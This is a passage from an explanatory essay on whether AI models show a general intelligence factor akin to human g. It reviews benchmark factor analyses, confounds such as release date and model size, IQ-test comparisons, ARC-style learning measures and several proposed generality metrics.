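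Zhu tested whether one number is enough by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, a simple average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. Three factors did better with the most accurate prediction methods, but methods based on decision trees did better with the single number. So a general score contains most of the useful information, and the three factors probably add a little more.

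Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 tasks. The factors included long-document comprehension, and social and ethical judgment. This result is not evidence against a general factor above the eight, because the method required the eight to be uncorrelated, which leaves nothing for a higher factor to explain. The researchers also kept every factor that accounted for more variance than a single task, a rule that often keeps too many. The factors are useful for showing how two models with almost the same popularity among users can have different strengths. The paper makes no claim about minds, and describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

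### Older and newer models

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone can produce strong correlations between their test scores. Similarly, if we tested children aged 4 to 16 together, their shoe sizes would correlate with their arithmetic scores because both increase with age. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

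Krakauer's data show how large this effect could be. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in scores on each of his five core benchmarks. If it accounted for 60 per cent on every benchmark and the scores had nothing else in common, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for 68 per cent of the variance.

To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. A model then does well if it beats the score expected for its date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. A straight line may not remove all of the trend, because progress sped up in 2024, but this is good evidence that the general factor isn't due only to newer models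 scoring higher.

Zhu made the same adjustment to newer data, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The true change could have been anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

Whether to remove the trend depends on what we want to know. As Zhu points out, the trend includes real progress. If newer models are better because more computing power went into them, adjusting for date removes part of what may cause the general factor. The adjusted figure is more relevant, however, to someone choosing between models released in the same month, who needs to know whether the one that writes better code will also be better at science.

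### Is the factor breaking up?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked and then declined. He divided the models into periods and analysed four benchmarks within each. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80 per cent among seven models from the following six months. It accounted for 64 per cent among the four later models, from the period when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. In his view, laboratories had all been building larger versions of the same thing and then began to specialise.

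The 64 per cent figure is almost worthless as evidence because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on the same benchmarks, which destroys any real correlation, the first component still explained at least 64 per cent of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, chance would produce this more often. Krakauer calls the finding descriptive, and none of his tests confirmed a second factor.

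His better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models from each of the first two periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent, which corresponds to the average correlation falling from 0.90 to 0.71. But with seven models, a single correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.95.

There are also explanations that don't involve specialisation. The models' average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, models have less room to differ, which lowers correlations, just as selecting people of similar ability does. The first period was also about twice as long as the second, so it contained more of the time trend. And if the factor had been falling apart since late 2024, it should have been hard to find in Zhu's data from July 2026, where the first component took 79 per cent.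 (Zhu used different benchmarks, so this isn't a direct test.)

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that after he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this to mean that models trade one ability for another, such as knowledge for coding. But removing the first component almost guarantees negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five benchmarks that vary equally, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another.

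Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with writing short programs at 0.53. These correlations could reflect narrower factors like the ones in human abilities, though the evidence from 19 models is only suggestive.

### Copies and relatives

All these studies treat each model as a separate case, like one person in a sample of people. If a leaderboard had 50 copies of one model and 50 copies of another, and the first model were better at every test, every correlation between tests would be exactly 1 and the first component would explain 100 per cent of the variance. This would look like overwhelming evidence for a general factor, but it would come from a single comparison between two models.

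Real leaderboards are a mild version of this. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models from a later edition of the Hugging Face leaderboard. Many were fine-tuned from a few base models, meaning that those models had been trained a little further. Others were merges, which combine several models into one.

Including copies of the same model makes results look more precise than they are, but copies don't seem to have created the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, although they identified duplicates partly by comparing names, a crude method. When Zhu kept only one version of each base model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5 to 90 per cent.

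Removing copies doesn't make the remaining models independent. Nearly all of them use the same type of neural network, the Transformer. Their training texts overlap heavily, and their developers try to do well on the same benchmarks. Kearns doubts that language models form a "population" in the statistical sense, since companies may release only the models that did well in private tests and the mix changes quickly. The usual margins of error assume a random sample from a stable population, so they are a poor guide to the correlations among next year's models.

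The family relationships also affect rankings. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's position on the general factor after adjusting for its size, type of tuning and submitter. Only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the top 1 per cent on the factor, though about 90 per cent of them were in the top 10 per cent.

### Is the factor just size?

The most obvious possible cause is a language model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the steepest gains among models of up to about 10 billion parameters.

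Hardy and colleagues separated each model's results into one general factor and a specific factor for each of six benchmarks. The general factor rose very consistently with model size (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfectly stable). Size had little consistent effect on most of the specific factors. The main exception was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that tests a lot of knowledge, where larger models did better than expected from their general ability.

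Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion created by model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the common variance, and model size accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in scores on that factor. When he included size in the calculation and allowed for scores flattening out near the bottom and top of the range, he found three main factors instead, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance.

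However, the dominant factor broke up even when Kearns allowed for the flattening without including size, with the three main factors accounting for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. All three factors also rose with size, which suggests that they correlate with one another and leaves room for a general factor above them. The factors may partly reflect how difficult the puzzles are. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, which fairly small models can learn, while the third covers keeping track of objects as people swap them, which is mostly limited to the largest models.

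In a simpler and more helpful analysis in the same thesis, Kearns predicted each model's puzzle scores from its size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but models of the same size still tend to be good or bad at many things at once.

Even if model size explained all of the general factor, it would be wrong to call the factor an illusion. If psychologists discovered that brain size caused all of *g*, they would have explained *g*, not shown that it doesn't exist. Size would make the factor illusory only if it raised benchmark scores without making models more capable.

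Researchers can also change a model's size and measure the effect, which they can't do with people's brains. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which Google's PaLM 2 took 27 tests at four sizes, from 3.9 to 16.1 billion parameters. Performance improved with size, though not evenly across the tests. An experiment like this could show that *g* is like height if the gains were also proportional to the tests' *g* loadings, but the extra effect of size on MMLU-Pro suggests that they aren't. Increasing a model's size may also raise its scores through many separate improvements rather than one general ability.

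### One ability or many developed together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each has to be improved separately. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do everything, so developers fund work on all the abilities.

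The deep world resembles Spearman's explanation of *g*. The contingent world may also have a common cause, but that cause is the developer's budget rather than something inside the model. A rich laboratory would produce models that are good at everything, just as a rich school might have both a good orchestra and a good football team.

The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak support for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is further evidence for it. Hardy and colleagues also found that models tuned to follow instructions did much better on an instruction-following benchmark than their general factor would predict, with no sign of a matching gain elsewhere. Early language models are evidence against the contingent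 world. They were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks without being trained for each one.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't prepared them for, and checking whether the results still follow the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with ten models and three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But scores on one component, puzzles with abstract pictures, correlated with those averages at only 0.09. With only ten models, the true value of that second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so more models need to be tested before drawing a conclusion from it.

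### Does a general factor need a shared architecture?

Some people argue that *g* exists because humans share one architecture. Everyone's brain has the same parts, connected in roughly the same way, so a difference in, for example, how well nerve cells work affects every ability at once. AI systems don't have to share an architecture, so on this view there is no reason to expect a general factor among them.

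A group of machines can lack a general factor. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, was better at Go than any human but couldn't do anything else. Suppose we test three such specialists on Go, translation and weather forecasting, and each scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the others. Every pair of tasks then correlates at −0.5, the opposite of a positive manifold.

One reply is that computing power could play the same role in machines as the quality of nerve cells does in people. Whatever a system's design, more computing power allows it to be larger, train for longer or consider more options before it acts, so systems with more of it should tend to do better on all kinds of tasks.

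This works for systems that can apply their computing power to any of the tasks. Ten times as much computing power would have made AlphaGo better at Go but still unable to translate. So computing power can produce a general factor only among systems that are already general, and whether a system is general depends on its architecture and training. The reply does show that such systems need not share a design, since two very different general learners could both improve at everything when given more computing power.

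The studies so far are not enough to settle the question, because almost all the models they cover are language models with similar designs. In Hardy and colleagues' data, differences in architecture accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in scores, while differences in who submitted the model accounted for about 9 per cent. Zhu tried to separate the effects of computing power and release date, using 58 versions whose training computation was known. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both lowered it by only 9.3. If computing power were a further cause of the factor, adjusting for both should have lowered the share more. But newer models also tend to use more computation, so the two effects are hard to separate in a sample this small.

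### Uneven abilities within one model

A model can be better at some tasks than others even when there is a strong general factor. For example, an AI agent might succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring other programs, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code.

These figures are compatible with a perfect correlation between the two kinds of task. If two earlier agents had succeeded at 60 and 70 per cent of the monitoring tasks and at 5 and 15 per cent of the coding tasks, every improvement in one would have come with an equal improvement in the other. A factor analysis would find a single factor, although all three agents were far better at monitoring than at coding. The analysis doesn't show this gap because it first subtracts each test's average from each agent's score.

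Conversely, a group of models could all be equally good at every task, like the Einstein clones, and so show no general factor.

An employer can't use the AI general factor to determine which jobs a model can do. A higher general score may predict that a model will do better than its predecessor at both monitoring and coding, but the model could still be unable to do most of the coding.

A gap between a model's success rates on two sets of tasks isn't always evidence of uneven ability, because one set may be harder. A person with ordinary abilities might solve 80 per cent of easy crosswords and 25 per cent of hard ones. To call a model's abilities uneven, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model, such as how well people do on the same tasks.

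Haznitrama and colleagues give a clearer example, because they changed a task's format but kept its content the same. Models had to search a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as pictures, and 0.99 when it also got a text description that added no new information. The format made no significant difference for the 11 people tested, though such a small sample could have missed a modest effect.

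## Putting humans and machines on one scale

Benchmarks that only models take can't show how a model compares with a person. The obvious alternative is to give models an IQ test, since test publishers already know how people score on it.

### Giving models an IQ test

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on most of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. It left out the parts that people complete by hand, such as arranging blocks. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted the scores to the usual IQ scale.

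| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Almost nobody has scores as far apart as Gemini 1.5 Flash's three, so their average of 101 doesn't necessarily mean that the model was about as intelligent as the average person. If two of the scores correlated at 0.5 among people, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a gap of 89 points would be nearly six standard deviations.

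An IQ score is useful mainly for what it predicts. Someone with an IQ of 101 can probably notice that a drawing of a chair is missing a leg, because people who score about average on the other tests usually can. But all six models tested scored near the bottom 0.1 per cent of people at finding the missing part of a picture.

A model with an IQ of 130 earned as many points on the test as a person with that IQ. But its score may not come from the same abilities or predict the same achievements, so it may not mean what a person's score means.

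One problem with comparing human and machine test scores is that the model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training data. A person who had memorised the answers would also get a high score, but psychologists would not accept that score as a measure of intelligence.

Models also lack a natural population that could supply norms. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder test for newer models, with number sequences of up to 1,600 items instead of nine, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. That shows how much Google's models have improved, but not how either model compares with a person.

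Finally, a model may reach the same answer in a different way than a person does. A person who repeats a list of digits has to remember them, but a model can look back at them in its prompt. Its working memory score is therefore more like that of a person who has written the digits down. On the box-searching task that Haznitrama and colleagues used, people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of past moves, so their difficulty was mainly in remembering the state of the search. The models always had the record, and some still did very badly because they struggled to use it.

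People and models also had different strengths. People solved about 81 per cent of a set of abstract picture puzzles, but only 43 to 44 per cent of similar puzzles made of letters and symbols. Models generally did better with text. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the tests that matched people's about as well as people's matched one another. For the other eight, the correlation with the human pattern was near zero or negative. This is a failure of measurement invariance, so a tester could put either people or models ahead by changing the mix of pictures and text.

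Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the models' architecture favours language and that larger models alone may not fix this, but their results for newer models make that less likely. They wrote 39 algebra problems about balancing scales in two versions, one in words and one in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 per cent of the problems in words and 28 per cent of those in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 per cent of both. Scores for finding what is missing from a picture rose more slowly, from 53 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 80 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The extreme gaps in the table come from 2024 models and may not be permanent.

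### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It scores an AI out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which comes from human psychology. A total of 100 would be AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
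|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models got zero for storing memories because they couldn't, for example, recall yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide this weakness by giving models very long prompts, which lets them use working memory in place of long-term memory.

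The definition specifies kinds of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the models by hand. A model therefore can't pass just by memorising a published test. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on them. But two graders may give the same model different totals.

The totals also depend on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74. If those three counted for 5 points each, it would score about 48. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a model could score 90 and still be unable to form any new memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

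*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects, more basically, that a century of research on people can't show that the adapted tests measure the same abilities in a machine, or that a score means the same thing for machines with different architectures. It also points out that the definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously. The case of EVR, the accountant with the high IQ who couldn't manage his life, suggests that this omission might matter a lot.

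Psychologists found the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities by studying how people differ. If every healthy adult had some ability to the same degree, factor analysis would not detect it, just as it would not find *g* among clones. A machine could therefore match people on all ten abilities but lack an ability so universal among people that nobody thought to test it.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are asking whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, not whether it has a human mind. That is a good defence of the low scores, because a model that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, whatever the right theory of human memory is. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model might pass the tests without having the other abilities of people who pass them.

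### A paradox in the marking

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) goes much further and argues that applying human tests to language models is meaningless. Reddy gave models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 questions based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and marked the 1,800 answers twice, once by requiring an exact match with the expected answer and once by having a language model judge whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175.

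On the knowledge questions, every model scored 100 per cent for exact matches but only 25 to 62 per cent from the judge. A marking error is a far more likely explanation than Reddy's, which is a deep incompatibility between human tests and machine minds, because an answer that exactly matches the expected one must also contain the right idea. Reddy's own example shows the opposite pattern. A model that says the capital of France is Paris and adds some history gets no marks for an exact match but full marks from the judge. The abstract also describes the models' accuracy on knowledge questions as both close to zero and 100 per cent.

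Reddy also calculates that the probability of eight models all getting perfect scores on 50 questions by chance is about 1 in 10¹²⁰, assuming each answer is a coin toss. The models would always get perfect scores if they could answer every question correctly, or if the marking program accepted every answer.

The paper's claim about *g* has even less support. Reddy presents a theorem that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts, and effects of how models split text into pieces. Reddy then states that this factor shares nothing with human *g*. The paper doesn't specify the function, prove the theorem or calculate a general factor from its own data. It includes the conclusion in its definition of the factor. Current knowledge couldn't establish the conclusion either, because psychologists still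 disagree about what causes human *g*. Correlations in what people learn might even be one of the causes, since people with a good education tend to know more about many subjects.

The study is still useful as a warning that a model's IQ score can depend heavily on how it is calculated. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an IQ of 121 by one standard method and 81 by another.

### Success at each level of difficulty

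*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for measuring how general an agent is without comparing it with others. The method needs a difficulty for every task. For a maze, this might depend on its size and the number of steps needed to solve it.

One measure of an agent's capability is the area under a curve that plots the share of tasks it solves at each difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder has a capability of 5. So does an agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 and none harder.

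To tell the two apart, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate a quantity they call spread:

spread = √(2*M* − capability²)

*M* is the area under a second curve, which plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty multiplied by that difficulty. Successes on hard tasks therefore add more to *M* than successes on easy ones. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

For the agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5, *M* is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. For the agent that solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10, *M* is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2. The two agents would get the same average score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. But we can predict exactly which tasks the first agent will solve, whereas the second might fail at a trivial one.

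A normalised version avoids infinite values. It is 1 for an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none harder, 0 for an agent that does equally well at every difficulty, and −1 for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems from 2021 or earlier. When 496 people tried to solve 23 mazes, their normalised generality averaged 0.31, and 13 per cent scored below zero. Some of these people were very general, even though no single factor accounted for more than 12.3 per cent of the variance. A person can therefore be general in this sense even when the group has hardly any general factor.

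Specialised programs were often capable without being general. On the letter sequences from Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, two programs built to detect regular steps solved some difficult sequences but failed easy ones with other patterns. Most people were more general, but in another test, where agents had to learn from rewards, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

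The results for rats were the most useful for interpreting an existing test. Researchers who ask rats to remember smells often count how many correct choices a rat makes before its first mistake, as if it remembered everything up to a limit. The ten rats in this analysis had an average generality of only 0.28. They sometimes made mistakes with few smells to remember and sometimes succeeded with many, so they probably had no fixed limit.

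Spearman suspected that *g* matters less among more able people, but in nearly all of these cases, more capable agents were no less general. The averages from different tests are hard to compare, however. A set of tests for people, chimpanzees and orangutans gave an average of 0.91, far above the average for people solving mazes, because the tasks and the method of calculating difficulty were different.

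The measure of generality depends heavily on how difficulty is calculated. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that identify iris species from flower measurements. One way of rating the difficulty of each flower gave a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality, and another gave 0.11. If difficulty is based on how many other agents fail, the result again depends on which agents are included. If it is based on what people find hard, a model that does well on text and poorly on pictures may look less general than it would on a scale designed for models.

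Generality also applies only to the tasks in the test. A chess program that solved every chess problem up to some difficulty could get a perfect score even if it couldn't do anything else. To compare a person and a machine on general intelligence, a tester would still have to decide which tasks to include.

### What each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and understanding other people's minds. Each question gets a rating from 0 to 5 or more on each scale for how much of that ability or knowledge it demands. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might require level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

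Written instructions with examples define each level of demand on the scales. A language model followed them to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and estimated each one's ability on every scale from how its success fell as demand rose. Adding another model to the study wouldn't change these estimates.

The approach resembles the Rasch model, except that it uses many scales and rates questions before anyone answers them. This lets us explain failures. Suppose an AI model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low, however strong its third ability is. In Hendrycks and colleagues' total, by contrast, a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another.

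Zhou and colleagues also rate features that make a question easier or harder without changing the abilities it needs. One is how unusual the question is, since a model is more likely to have memorised a common one. Another is volume. A model that gets each addition right 95 per cent of the time will get ten right in a row only about 60 per cent of the time, even though ten additions are no harder to understand than one.

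The study found that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended, either because they also demand other abilities or because they lack questions at some levels of difficulty. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and understanding minds. The ratings also predicted which new questions a model would answer correctly, and did so better than methods based on the text alone, especially for unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

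This is better evidence than a human norm provides that the scores mean something for language models. But all 15 agents were language models, so the study doesn't show that the same scales work for people. Researchers could test this by having people answer the same questions. If a person and a model with the same estimated abilities succeeded equally often at each level of demand, the scales would be fair to both.

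Researchers also disagree about which scales to include. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative about AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give these two abilities a fifth of the total score.

### How quickly an agent learns

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system good at almost any task with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two people learn a new game and reach the same level, one after an hour of practice and the other after a year, the faster learner has shown more intelligence by this standard.

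His ARC tests use puzzles that are unlikely to resemble anything the test-taker has practised. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had solved 84.7 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 at 17 cents per puzzle, and 33.6 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 at 23 cents per puzzle.

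Eight systems had results on both the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and a non-public set. All eight scored lower on the non-public set, by 5 to 38 percentage points. The non-public puzzles are harder, which may explain the gap, but familiarity with the public puzzles could also have raised scores on them.

A percentage of puzzles solved still measures skill rather than learning. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and the score won't show that they did. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is designed to measure learning directly by putting people and AI agents in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents it as the first formal way to compare how efficiently humans and AI learn.

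*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores an AI on each level of a game by dividing the number of actions a strong human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. The highest possible score for a level is 115 per cent.

Squaring can change which agent scores higher. Suppose the human needs 10 actions on each of two levels that count equally. Agent A needs 10 on one and 100 on the other, so it scores 100 per cent and 1 per cent, an average of about 50 per cent. Agent B needs 15 on both and averages 44 per cent. Without squaring, A would average 55 per cent and B 67 per cent.

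This score also depends on which people set the baseline. If the human had needed 20 actions instead of 10, the AI that needed 100 would have scored 4 per cent, not 1. The score counts only actions in the game, so it leaves out earlier training and any reasoning between actions. A person starts a new game with years of experience, while a model has been trained on most of the public internet. Chollet's definition requires some way to count both, which nobody has found. The score is useful for studying behaviour in an unfamiliar game, but it measures only part of what he meant by intelligence.

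### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the search for one scale is a mistake. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they see no neutral way to sort and weigh all possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible one would give a very different number.

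They also question why human abilities should set the standard. People can't detect electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. Judging people by those abilities would be as unfair as judging a chess program by whether it can find its way to city hall.

The terms "familiar" for human intelligence and "strange" for AI describe how similar a system is to us, not how intelligent it is. A strange intelligence may be superhuman at one task and make absurd mistakes at another. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle might still be very capable, just as intelligent people can fall for optical illusions. Because abilities can be this uneven, a high score on an IQ test isn't evidence that a model has all the abilities of a person with that score.

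This is good advice about individual tests, but the argument against any overall ranking is weaker. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses much information to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. But AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so a single number can summarise the differences between models quite well, even if it can't do so for the differences between a model and a person.

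Some rankings don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Leike and Hutter showed that no agent can outrank another in this way across all possible environments, but people rarely need to compare agents in all of them. Comparing GPT-5 with an educated adult is harder. The adult scores higher, but only because the scoring gives no credit for doing better than an educated adult. If it did, the answer would depend on how much weight GPT-5's superhuman abilities got relative to the memory it lacks.

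### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is enough to test this, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They argue that evaluators need only the first assumption.

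Their evidence is that a model's scores on the ARC tests don't closely track how much users like it or how well it does at practical tasks. They also argue that scores on different tasks can correlate because the tasks make overlapping demands, as in Thomson's theory of *g*, so there is no need to assume a common ability.

Their own account of generality has problems, however. They first define it as average performance across tasks, then argue that an average is inadequate because it can't distinguish a system that fails at easy tasks from one that fails at hard tasks. They turn to the idea of spread from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues but use a different formula, which measures how widely an agent's successes are scattered around their average difficulty. The two formulas give very different results:

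| What the agent solves | Generality, 2021 formula | Generality, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | infinite | 0.31 |
| Everything up to difficulty 10 | infinite | 0.11 |
| Only tasks between 9 and 10 | 0.24 | 3.46 |

Under the new formula, an agent's generality score falls when it learns to solve harder tasks in addition to easy ones. The specialist, which fails every task below difficulty 9, gets the highest generality score of the three agents.

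Dhar and colleagues could fix this by going back to the original formula, but they would still have to choose the tasks and weight them, as Legg and Hutter did. Average success over a weighted range of tasks is close to what Legg and Hutter called intelligence, so replacing that word doesn't avoid the hardest choice, which is the tasks and their weights.

The idea of an underlying ability is still useful. To predict from a model's past successes how it will do on a task nobody has given it, we have to assume that something about the model carries over. Zhou and colleagues make this assumption when they estimate a model's abilities from one set of questions and use them to predict its answers to another. The predictions are good, which is a reason to keep the abilities in the theory, though it doesn't show that there is only one ability or that people have the same ones.
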